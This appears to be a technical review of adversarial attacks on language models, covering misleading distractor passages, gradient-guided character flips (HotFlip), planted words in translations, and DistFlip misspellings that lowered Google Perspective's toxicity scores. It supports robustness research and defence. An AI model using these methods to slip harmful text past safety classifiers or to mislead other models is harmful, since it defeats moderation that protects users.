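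Large language models usually answer from a prompt, without training on the benchmark's examples, so they have less opportunity to learn shortcuts specific to one dataset. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether word overlap still misled such models. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and an older attack called AddDoc, which adds paragraphs worded like the question. AddDoc had sharply lowered the scores of fine-tuned readers, but Llama-2-70B scored 53.9 F1 without it and 54.6 with it, and the scores of two other open models didn't fall either.

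Bhuiya and colleagues then wrote distractors that form a complete but false chain of facts. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The genuine paragraphs identify the game as Spy Hunter and credit a remake to Adam Dawes, and GPT-4 gave that answer. The false paragraphs describe Road Blaster, a 1983 vehicular combat game supposedly developed by Atari rather than Bally Midway, and credit its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. With these paragraphs in the prompt, GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

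To produce such paragraphs, a program changes a detail in the question's two sub-questions, for example "home games" to "playoff games". GPT-4 then writes paragraphs that answer the altered sub-questions. These replace irrelevant paragraphs already in the prompt, so the number of paragraphs does not increase.

GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1 and Llama-2-70B from 67.7 to 53.2. Losses grew with the number of false paragraphs. GPT-3.5 lost 20.6 points with two and 35.4 with four, while GPT-4 lost 14 points with four.

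Longformer, a fine-tuned reader, did worst when all the false paragraphs imitated the sub-question that asks for the final answer, as one would expect from a model that matches words. The language models did worse when the false paragraphs covered both sub-questions. Three of the four also did worse when the false paragraphs formed a single chain than when they were unconnected, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better.

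These examples are mostly valid. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 examples in which they had changed an ordinary word and threw out 13 because a false paragraph contained a contradiction. They also read 100 of the 547 examples in which they had changed a name, and found no contradictions. In a small user study, people had no difficulty finding the right answers.

### Irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems

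Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, moved the test to school arithmetic. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, generates each problem from a graph that records which quantities depend on which. The generator can therefore add quantities that have no effect on the answer, and a program can check every line of a model's working. One problem gives these facts, slightly reworded here:

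- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus is the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets, Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and Arts Campus's Meat Markets.
- Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

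The number of Meat Markets on Arts Campus depends on the number of Zion Markets, which depends on the number of T&T Supermarkets on Arts Campus. There are 3 T&T Supermarkets, so there are 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets and 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC keeps its numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so the expected answer is 1.

The facts about Engineering Campus and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The Engineering Campus fact is easy to ignore because nothing else uses it. The Seafood fact is harder to handle because it includes all three quantities in the solution and comes before the number of Meat Markets is known. A model that works through the list in order will reach this addition before it has computed one of the numbers.

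GSM-DC's main measure, step accuracy, gives credit only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the working has already defined. A solution that adds up the Seafood Supermarkets too early therefore gets no credit, even if its final answer is right. On problems with five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final answers also got worse but stayed more accurate than the working.

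Yang and colleagues also fit a curve in which the error rate grows in proportion to $m^{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a $\delta$ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value seems inconsistent with the accuracies they report. Going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by $15^{0.49} \approx 3.8$, but an error rate that starts at 57% can't double without exceeding 100%. A rise from 57% to 81% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13.

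Training on distractors helped here as well. A one-billion-parameter Llama model solved 35.9% of the distractor problems within its training range (up to 15 steps) after training on clean problems, and 78.0% after training on problems with many distractors. Its score on clean problems did not fall. On longer problems, the scores were 13.2% and 18.6%, respectively. All the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the gain may not carry over to distractors built differently, as AddSentMod showed for earlier retraining.

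In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) reduced the damage without training on added distractors. They extended Bangla arithmetic problems with three kinds of irrelevant fact: a similar quantity belonging to someone else, another property of the same objects, or a planned event that was cancelled. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers had not changed. Models that wrote out ordinary step-by-step solutions lost up to 41 points. Qwen 3 models, which had been trained to reason at length before answering, lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text.

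In DAGGER, the model instead writes the calculation as a graph and marks each quantity that the answer doesn't need. A program then computes the result from the rest. With ordinary step-by-step solutions, Gemma 3 12B lost 22.5 and 23.6 points on the two sets of problems. With the graph format, it lost 12.7 and 13.1 points before training, and 14.4 and 12.0 afterwards. Training raised the model's overall accuracy, but the loss was already smaller with the format alone. Since the training data had no added distractors, the model can't have learned patterns in the generated distractors, as BiDAF did with AddSent.

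### Reasoning models and attention to the distractor

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, the broadest test of reasoning models. It adds distracting text to eleven existing benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to questions about documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% when the prompt included a random document, and by 38.3% when it included a distractor that another language model had written to resemble the question.

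The averages combine very different results across tasks. With look-alike distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on one set of multi-document questions but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 lost more on the mathematics (34.6 points) than on the documents (12.8 points). Some of the losses on documents may come from invalid examples, since the filter Lee and colleagues describe removes distractors that help with the answer but does not check whether a false passage leaves the right answer clear.

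As distractors became more similar to the question, the models became less accurate and wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning, so prompt length alone does not explain the extra text. Lee and colleagues interpret the longer reasoning as a sign that the models were checking whether the similar text mattered.

They also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes as the model computes the next one. They gave a small reasoning model with four billion parameters simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. The model put far more attention on these distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, since a problem that is hard for other reasons could produce both.

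Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, intervened on attention directly. They used irrelevant text that offers no rival answer. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for "Berlin". In five open models of up to about eight billion parameters, they looked for the attention heads involved, which are units that each compute their own attention weights. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention to it from the question. The score for "Berlin" fell mainly because the heads then carried less information from the question.

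Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten attention heads per model from attending to the text before the question. On average over four tasks, this restored 57% of the accuracy that the models had lost because of the irrelevant text. The result is better evidence that attention to irrelevant text causes errors, at least in small models. Distractors that contain a wrong answer may cause errors in other ways.

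Lee and colleagues trained models to resist distractors and had the most success with reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for identifying the useful passage as well as for answering correctly. Under look-alike distractors, this raised one small model's average score from 24.6 to 33.4, while ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers lowered it to 16.7. They took the training and test questions from different sources, but wrote the look-alike distractors for both by the same procedure.

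### Inserted text and searched text on newer models

These tests of language models all insert distractors prepared in advance, as AddOneSent does, rather than searching for the text that harms a particular model most. The best models of 2026 lose little accuracy on such tests.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of them, even with its reasoning switched off. But an average can stay still while single answers change. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. Zhang and colleagues measure instability as the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

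$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If accuracy rises from 50% to 70% on one question and falls from 70% to 50% on another, average accuracy doesn't change, but the instability is 20 points. After a correction for sampling noise, GPT-5.5's instability was 4.9 points on its worst benchmark, where the tenth of questions with the largest drops lost an average of 12.2 points. For Mistral Large 3, the tenth with the largest drops lost 53.2 points.

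The changes were almost uncorrelated between models, so knowing which questions go wrong on one model is little help in attacking another. The pseudo-words are random rather than adversarial, but they show that small disturbances can change some answers, and an attacker could look for those answers.

Distractors that look more relevant do more harm, and reasoning seems to protect against them. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 unneeded rules to logic problems. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 54.7% without reasoning, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% with high reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than one percentage point, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more than nine. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which is consistent with these results because they compared easier and harder distractors, and a model may both write more and fail more on the harder ones.

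However, reasoning training does not guarantee that a model will ignore irrelevant text. In a similar test of open models, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, while two other models still answered everything correctly with 128. None of these studies includes the strongest closed models of late 2026.

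Distracting text is a much harder test when it is found by a search. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model write distracting additions to multiple-choice questions, with a separate addition aimed at each wrong option. They ran the target model several times on each version and kept extending the versions it answered correctly least often. An automatic check rejected additions that changed the question's meaning, and a length limit kept them short. The performance of models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by about 45% on average.

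Comparing that figure with GPT-5.5's 0.9 points can't show progress, because both the models and the attacks differ. The attack behind that figure selected questions that looked easy to disturb, then searched for damaging text. A fair comparison would run the same search on the newer models.

The closest recent evidence comes from a study that reworded questions and added no distractor sentences. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model depart from the documents it was given. These rewordings reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the documents by up to 50%.

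## Ebrahimi et al. 2018: changing single characters by following the gradient

HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2018) makes a text classifier choose the wrong label by changing a few characters in the input. It is a white-box attack that uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the effect of every possible single-character change at once. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to try the changes one by one.

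In their best-known example, a news item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, a South African township, ends "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labels it World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switches the label to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

### Estimating the effect of one flip

A flip replaces one character with another. Suppose the alphabet has only three symbols, "d", "n" and "P". The one-hot vector for "d" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "P" is (0, 0, 1), so flipping "d" to "P" means adding (−1, 0, 1). More generally, a flip of the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word from $a$ to $b$ is a vector $\vec{v}$ with −1 in the place for $a$, +1 in the place for $b$, and zeros everywhere else in the text. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is the gradient multiplied by this vector:

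$$\nabla_x J(x, y)^{\top} \vec{v} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}}^{(b)} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}}^{(a)}$$

The zeros drop out, leaving the slope for the new character minus the slope for the old one. The gradient contains a slope for every character at every position. Ranking every possible flip therefore takes only one forward pass, which runs the text through the model to get the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the slopes.

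Here is how the ranking might look for the Soweto item, with invented slopes:

| Change | Slope of old character | Slope of new character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mood → moon | −0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| mood → mooP | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| township → townshiq | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

By these numbers the best flip is "moon", which a classifier might associate with science. But "moon" is a real word and would change the sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allow a change only if the new word is not in the vocabulary, so the attack uses "mooP" instead.

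The other two flips are real examples. In the classifier's actual output, "mooP" lowered the probability of World from 57% to at most 5%, so the loss rose by at least 2.4. Ebrahimi's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, gives "townshiq" as an example of a failed attack. Although "townshiq" looks no less wrong to a reader than "mooP", it lowered the probability of World only to 52%, raising the loss by about 0.09.

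### Insertions and deletions as chains of flips

The model stores each word in a fixed number of places and fills the unused ones with blanks. Inserting a character therefore pushes all the later characters of the word one place to the right. For example, to turn "past" into "pas!t", the fourth place changes from "t" to "!" and the fifth from a blank to "t". That makes two flips, and the estimate for the insertion is the sum of their estimates:

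$$\big[g_j(b) - g_j(c_j)\big] + \sum_{k=j+1}^{n} \big[g_k(c_{k-1}) - g_k(c_k)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the inserted character, $n$ is the number of places, $c_k$ is the character currently at place $k$ of the word, and $g_k(c)$ is the slope for character $c$ at that place. Each place after the insertion takes $c_{k-1}$, the character to its left. A deletion shifts the later characters left instead. "Actor" becomes "actr" when the fourth place changes from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to a blank. Deleting the first letter of "lowered" takes seven flips, though a reader sees one edit.

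A long chain can have a large total simply because it has many terms. To compare edits fairly, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each estimate by the length of its vector. Every flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so a chain of $N$ flips has length $\sqrt{2N}$. Suppose the insertion in "past" has an estimate of 3.0 and some single flip has an estimate of 2.4. The insertion scores $3.0/\sqrt{4} = 1.5$ and the flip scores $2.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.7$, so the flip now ranks first. They tried two ways of measuring the length and found that normalising by either made little difference in practice.

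### Searching for several changes

One flip is often not enough. The simplest extension is a greedy search, which makes the best flip, computes a new gradient and repeats. But the best first flip isn't necessarily part of the best pair, so HotFlip normally uses a beam search. It keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts, computes a gradient for each, ranks all their possible next flips, and again keeps the best $b$. The search stops when the classifier changes its label or when the attack reaches its limit of $r$ changes.

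With a beam of $b$ texts and a budget of $r$ changes, HotFlip's search takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. An exhaustive search without gradients would run the model on every flip of every text in the beam, which takes about $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ symbols. For a beam of 10, a budget of 5 changes, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 96 symbols, HotFlip needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exhaustive search needs 960,000 forward passes.

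The original HotFlip ranks a sequence of changes by adding up the estimated increases in loss from all its steps. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) applies a later version to translation. This version uses the true loss of the text so far and an estimate only for the next step. The forward pass already computes the true loss, so the better ranking requires no extra runs of the model.

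### When the estimate misleads

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current text, but a flip replaces a whole character. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant between the original text and the changed one, and in a neural network it usually doesn't. Attacks on images can mostly avoid this problem by taking tiny steps, which isn't possible when replacing one character with another.

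Flips also interact. If two flips fall in the same word, making the first may substantially alter the gradient that favored the second. HotFlip reduces this problem by recomputing the gradient after each change.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou compared the estimates with the true changes in loss on German sentences, with one flip in every word. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the estimates ranked the sentences perfectly. The estimates are therefore good enough to find promising flips, but not reliably the best ones.

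Ebrahimi et al. measured the effect of these errors by comparing HotFlip with a search that computed the true loss for every candidate. The texts had 44 characters on average, and both methods eventually misled the classifier on all of them. One flip was enough for 59% of the texts with the exact search and 34% with HotFlip. On average, HotFlip made about one more flip per text but was 90 times faster, even though its beam was twice as wide. The exact search has about 3,500 candidates to test for the first flip alone, so the number of model runs would suggest a much larger speedup. The measured speedup is probably smaller because a graphics processor can run many candidates at the same time.

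Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tried a compromise called HotFlip+ in *White-to-Black*, which uses the gradient to discard most flips and then runs the model on the rest. Against a classifier that detects abusive comments, HotFlip+ needed 3.2 flips on average, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of ten, but each attack took nearly three times as long.

The attack runs the classifier on the altered text before it stops, so a bad estimate from the gradient can waste an edit but can't cause a failed attack to be counted as a success.

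### Results on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on AG News. The classifier builds a vector for each word from its characters and then processes the sequence of word vectors. The attack used a beam size of ten, could change at most 10% of an article's characters, and ran on a tenth of the 7,600 test articles.

Ebrahimi et al. also set a minimum confidence for the wrong label, so that merely tipping an uncertain prediction didn't count as a success. Even when the classifier had to give the wrong label with at least 90% confidence, the beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. At a minimum of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. The one-letter change to "mood" is therefore smaller than a typical attack requires. In his dissertation, Ebrahimi reports that only 30% of the successful attacks needed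 one or two changes.

About 80% of the changes were flips. Ebrahimi et al. also tested each kind of edit alone on texts of up to 25 words. Flips overturned 99.39% of the correct predictions, insertions 82.92% and deletions 79.26%. Flips may have done better than deletions because the attacker can choose both the place and the new character, rather than only the place.

For comparison, Ebrahimi and colleagues built a black-box attacker called Key\*. It extends an earlier method that imitates typing errors by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. Key\* can use any character in the alphabet, but it picks changes at random and queries the classifier to see their effect. It was much less successful than HotFlip at every level of confidence.

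In the dissertation, making as many changes as HotFlip had made, but at random, misled the classifier 2.7% of the time. When Ebrahimi ran the full beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient, the success rate rose only to 6.2%. The search therefore adds little on its own, and nearly all of HotFlip's success comes from the gradient.

However, these results don't show that an attacker needs the gradient, which mainly saves time. Key\* and the random search are weak baselines. The exact search that Ebrahimi et al. used for comparison found shorter attacks than HotFlip did, and it needs only the model's probabilities, which a black-box attacker can often get.

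HotFlip's altered articles also had a fairly small effect on a second character-based classifier with a different design. This classifier normally got 9.07% of articles wrong. Its error rate rose to 9.63% with random flips and to 12.20% with flips chosen for the first classifier.

### Why one letter can change a word's meaning for the model

A classifier that works with whole words typically replaces every unknown word with the same "unknown" symbol, so a misspelling removes a word but can't turn it into another. A character-based classifier computes a vector for any string of letters, even one it has never seen, so a misspelled word's vector may be close to that of an unrelated word.

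Ebrahimi and colleagues looked up the nearest words for several altered strings:

| Original | Altered | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The original word is not among the five nearest in any of these cases. "Actr" is still close to words about acting, but "llps" is no longer close to words about mountains. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that character-based models pack their word vectors more densely, so a small change in spelling is more likely to move a word to a different meaning.

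Ebrahimi et al. chose the words in the table because the original word had dropped out of the list, so the table can't show how often this happens. The dissertation provides better evidence by measuring that flips chosen by HotFlip moved a word's vector much further from its original position than random flips did.

### Whether people still read the articles correctly

Because HotFlip rejects flips that produce a known word, most of its changes look like typing errors, which readers are good at ignoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with 600 articles that the classifier had labelled correctly. They altered 300 of them so that the classifier mislabelled every one, and at least three crowdworkers labelled each of the 600 articles. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

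The changes that reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to zero lowered people's accuracy by less than two points. The classifier's figures are extreme because the researchers chose articles it had classified correctly and then attacks that had worked. Still, the small drop in human accuracy is good evidence that most of the examples were valid.

People disagreed with the official label on one unaltered article in eight, which suggests that some of the labels are debatable. Ebrahimi et al. examined four altered articles on which all the workers had chosen the same wrong label. One was about a trade dispute between the European Union and the United States. The workers chose World and the official label was Business, but either seems defensible. Only one of the four errors seems to have been caused by the attack. The text joked about buying "a PC museum" on eBay, and the attack changed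 this to "a P\museul". Without the reference to computers, the workers labelled the article Business instead of Science/Technology. This example is probably invalid, because the edit removed information that a reader needed to classify the article.

### Training on flipped characters

HotFlip is fast enough to use during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated altered copies of the training articles as the classifier learned, flipping 20% of the characters. To save time, they computed one gradient for each article and made all the highest-ranked flips at once. They compared this method with two other forms of adversarial training. One added Key\* examples, and the other, adapted from earlier work, added noise to the numbers that represent each character, without producing readable text.

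| Training | Error on ordinary articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise in the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With Key\* examples | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples clearly worked best of the three, and the classifier also got about 47 fewer of the 7,600 ordinary articles wrong. Key\* examples hardly helped, because most random flips don't mislead the classifier and so give it little to learn from.

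But an attack that still succeeds 69% of the time is a serious threat. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the training and test attacks. The training attack chooses all its flips from a single gradient, computed before any flip is made, so it can't account for how they interact. The test attack computes new gradients after every flip, uses a beam search to follow ten candidates in parallel, and continues until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. The obvious solution is to train on the test attack, but repeatedly running a beam search for each of more than 100,000 articles would take a great deal of computation.

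The defence gave some protection against the stronger search, which needed more flips against the retrained classifier than against the ordinary one. Ebrahimi et al. left insertions and deletions out of the training because they took too long to generate, and left them out of the test as well, so the retrained classifier's resistance to them is unknown.

### Replacing whole words

The same arithmetic works if each one-hot vector stands for a word instead of a character. The slope for "terrific" minus the slope for "good" estimates how much the loss would change if "terrific" replaced "good". Later researchers used this estimate to build triggers that work on almost any input. But a new word can easily change the meaning of the text, unlike most misspellings.

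Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only under three conditions:

1. The two words' vectors must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
2. Both words must be the same part of speech.
3. The original must not be a very common function word such as "the", and the new word must not be another form of the original, such as its plural.

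With one or two replacements per review, the attack succeeded on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those that the sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. One reviewer conceded that a dull film at least has "a good name", and replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the label. The classifier apparently gave more weight to one strongly positive word than to the complaint around it. Another replacement changed "exudes" to "infuses" in a sentence about an actor who exudes no charm. It satisfies the three conditions but is less convincing, because the new sentence isn't quite natural English.

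Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to threaten word-based models much. That is true of their attack, but it depends heavily on the attack's strict conditions and two-word limit. Later synonym attacks allow many more replacements and succeed far more often, but the extra replacements may make their examples invalid.

### Removing a word from a translation, or planting one

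In their translation paper, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou moved from attacking models that output labels to attacking models that output whole sentences. They cite as motivation a wrongful arrest caused by Facebook's system translating an Arabic greeting meaning "good morning" as "attack them". The system had mistaken the phrase for one that differed by a single character.

Ebrahimi et al. attacked character-based systems that translate French, German and Czech into English, and added a fourth kind of edit, swapping two neighbouring characters. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. The French system normally scored about 37. One gradient-guided flip in every word reduced its score to 4.3, and one random flip in every word reduced it to 7.0. For insertions in German, the scores were 3.9 with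 the gradient and 4.3 at random. Because random edits did nearly as much damage as gradient-guided ones, these untargeted attacks show little about what the gradient adds.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore gave the attacker more specific goals. In what they call a controlled attack, the aim is to remove one chosen word from the translation. The attack follows the gradient of the loss for that word alone and ignores the rest of the sentence. In a targeted attack, the aim is to put a particular new word in its place, so the attack lowers the loss for the new word:

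$$\text{controlled: maximise } J(x, y_t) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: maximise } -J(x, y_{t'})$$

Here $y_t$ is the word to remove and $y_{t'}$ is the word to insert. One German sentence calls a man a violin maker and "Psychotherapeut". After the attack changed this to "Psy6hothearpeiut", the English translation called him a psychopath. In an example from the dissertation, a few edits to a sentence about autism changed "a very rare suffering" to a "very common" one in the translation. Someone reading only the English would have no reason to suspect either error.

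An attack that turned the whole sentence into gibberish would also remove the chosen word, so the definition of success has to exclude this. Ebrahimi and colleagues imagine a perfect attack, which changes only the chosen word, and compare the actual result with it:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

$T$ is the original translation, $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the translation after the attack, and $T_p$ is the translation a perfect attack would produce. A higher threshold $\alpha$ requires the attack to leave more of the sentence intact.

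The researchers plot success rates as curves against $\alpha$ and give no exact figures. The gradient-guided attack succeeded in removing a word far more often than the random one at every threshold. In French sentences, it needed 1.9 character changes on average and about 2,300 queries, while the random attack needed 7.7 changes and about 8,900 queries. The two took similar time because the gradient-guided attack also has to run backward passes and sort the results.

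Planting a word is much harder, because these translation systems choose from about 50,000 to 70,000 words, whereas a news classifier has only three wrong labels. The researchers made the task easier by aiming for the word that the system ranked second most likely. Even so, the success rates were no higher than 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech. When they aimed for the hundredth most likely word, the rate was less than a tenth as high. In one such success, the attack turned "competition" into "throwaway" by changing the German "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". An attacker who needs one exact word in the output will therefore usually fail or leave obvious signs of tampering.

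Adversarial training raised the French system's score under attack from 5.4 to 31.9, while its score on ordinary sentences fell only from 37.5 to 37.2. It took about three times as long as ordinary training. It seemed to work much better than it had for news articles, but the translation system was tested with the same quick attack it trained on, which makes one edit in every word and chooses them all from a single gradient. The news classifier had faced a stronger attack than the one it trained on. The result therefore doesn't show that translation is easier to defend, and a beam search might well have undone much of the gain.

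Training on random edits of the same four kinds raised the score under attack to only 13.6.

### Teaching another network to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip attacks each text from scratch, without using the results of earlier attacks. Gil and colleagues trained a network, DistFlip, to predict HotFlip's choices. This is a form of distillation, in which a fast network learns to reproduce the output of a slower procedure.

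They trained their own classifier to detect toxic (rude or disrespectful) comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each a low probability of being toxic. Each flip became a training example for DistFlip, with the comment before the flip as the input and the position and new character that HotFlip selected as the correct output. Once trained, DistFlip takes a comment and outputs a flip without using a gradient or a search.

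The best version of DistFlip needed an average of 5.05 flips to change the classifier's decision. HotFlip needed slightly fewer, 4.5 with a beam size of ten and 4.6 with a beam size of five, but DistFlip was 19 to 39 times faster. Choosing flips at random took 56 on average. The averages are high partly because some comments, about 15% of the total, repeat the same insult many times. On the remaining comments, DistFlip needed fewer than two flips on average.

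DistFlip doesn't need access to the model it attacks, so Gil and colleagues tried it on Perspective, a Google service that scores the toxicity of comments and whose model is private. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer flagged them, then sent them to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", though some of these moved only to Perspective's middle category, "uncertain". In an example from another version of DistFlip, changing "die" to "dke" lowered a comment's score from 0.82 to 0.32. In a separate test with a slightly weaker version of DistFlip, the changes had little effect on people, who judged 87.6% of the altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of the originals.

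This looks like much better transfer than Ebrahimi found between his two news classifiers. One likely reason is that toxicity often depends on one or two offensive words, so any model that fails to recognise the misspelled insult will make the same mistake. If so, the gradient may have contributed little beyond locating the insult. Gil and colleagues could have settled this by testing random misspellings of the same words on Perspective, but they didn't. Ebrahimi mentions an earlier experiment by other researchers in which writing "idiiot" for "idiot" lowered a comment's score from 84% to 20%.

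### Character attacks on models that read word pieces

HotFlip's character version works only on models that take characters as input. Most later language models take tokens instead, which are often whole words or pieces of words. These models have no gradient for a single letter, and changing one letter can change how the whole word is split into tokens.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, got around this by not using the gradient. Their attack, Charmer, puts a space in each position and records the loss to find which positions matter. It then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats the process. This is close to the exact search that Ebrahimi had found too slow, but it tries every character at far fewer positions.

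Charmer succeeded against BERT, a widely used pretrained model, on 98.51% of AG News articles, with 3.68 edits on average. A faster version overturned between 93% and 97% of the correct answers of Llama 2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on three classification tasks, usually with two or three edits. Pretraining and a different way of splitting text had therefore not removed the weakness to character edits, at least in models of that generation.

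Adversarial training again gave only partial protection. On film reviews, it reduced the success rate of single-character attacks on BERT from 64.02% to 20.34%. But accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.43% to 87.20%, a larger drop than for Ebrahimi's news classifier. The remaining 20% also understates the risk, because an attacker may well make more than one edit.

Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the model seems a more natural defence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested one that groups similarly spelled words, so that the model receives the same input for a word and its common misspellings. Charmer succeeded only 0.96% of the time when it followed the rules that the designers of such defences had assumed, such as leaving a word's first and last letters unchanged and using only lowercase English letters. When the researchers dropped only the lowercase rule, the success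 rate rose to 98.09%. "MooP" breaks both rules because it has a capital letter at the end.

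## Typos and routine edits: how undesigned noise differs from an attack

HotFlip and Charmer search for the misspelling that does the most damage, whereas most ordinary typos do no harm. A test with ordinary typos measures a model's average performance over likely changes, while an attack measures its worst-case performance within a limit on how much the text may change, so a model can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

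### An average and a worst case for the same classifier

In a text of 200 characters drawn from an alphabet of 96 symbols, each character could change into any of 95 others, so there are 200 × 95 = 19,000 possible substitutions. If 19 of them make a classifier choose the wrong label, one random substitution has a 0.1% chance of causing an error, and the probability that at least one of $n$ independent tries does so is $1 - 0.999^n$.

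| Method | Chance of changing the label |
|---|---|
| One random substitution | 0.1% |
| Best of 1,000 random substitutions | 63% |
| Best of 3,000 random substitutions | 95% |
| Search of all 19,000 | 100% |

If every text in a test set were like this one, and the classifier labelled all the originals correctly, it would score 99.9% on texts with one random typo and 0% under the complete search.

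The rows differ only in how many substitutions someone can try before choosing one, so an attacker with enough queries can succeed by luck, without a gradient. Key\*, the random attacker that did much worse than HotFlip, already had this advantage over ordinary typos. Allowing more substitutions widens the gap between attacks and typos. With two substitutions, an attacker can choose from about 180 million altered texts, while a random pair includes one of the 19 harmful substitutions only about 0.2% of the time.

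Real typos aren't spread evenly over the 19,000 substitutions, because people often hit neighbouring keys. Ordinary typing may never cause the error if none of the 19 substitutions that trigger it is a likely slip, but the error rate could be much higher than 0.1% if several are common. The result of a noise test therefore depends on which typos it assumes people make.

Write $C$ for the classifier, $x$ for a text with correct label $y$, $N(x)$ for the noisy versions of $x$ weighted by how likely they are, and $A(x)$ for the set of versions an attacker may choose from. The two kinds of accuracy are:

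$$\text{noise: } \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N(x)}\, \mathbb{1}[C(x') = y] \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \min_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbb{1}[C(x') = y]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[C(x') = y]$ is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single harmful version makes the minimum 0.

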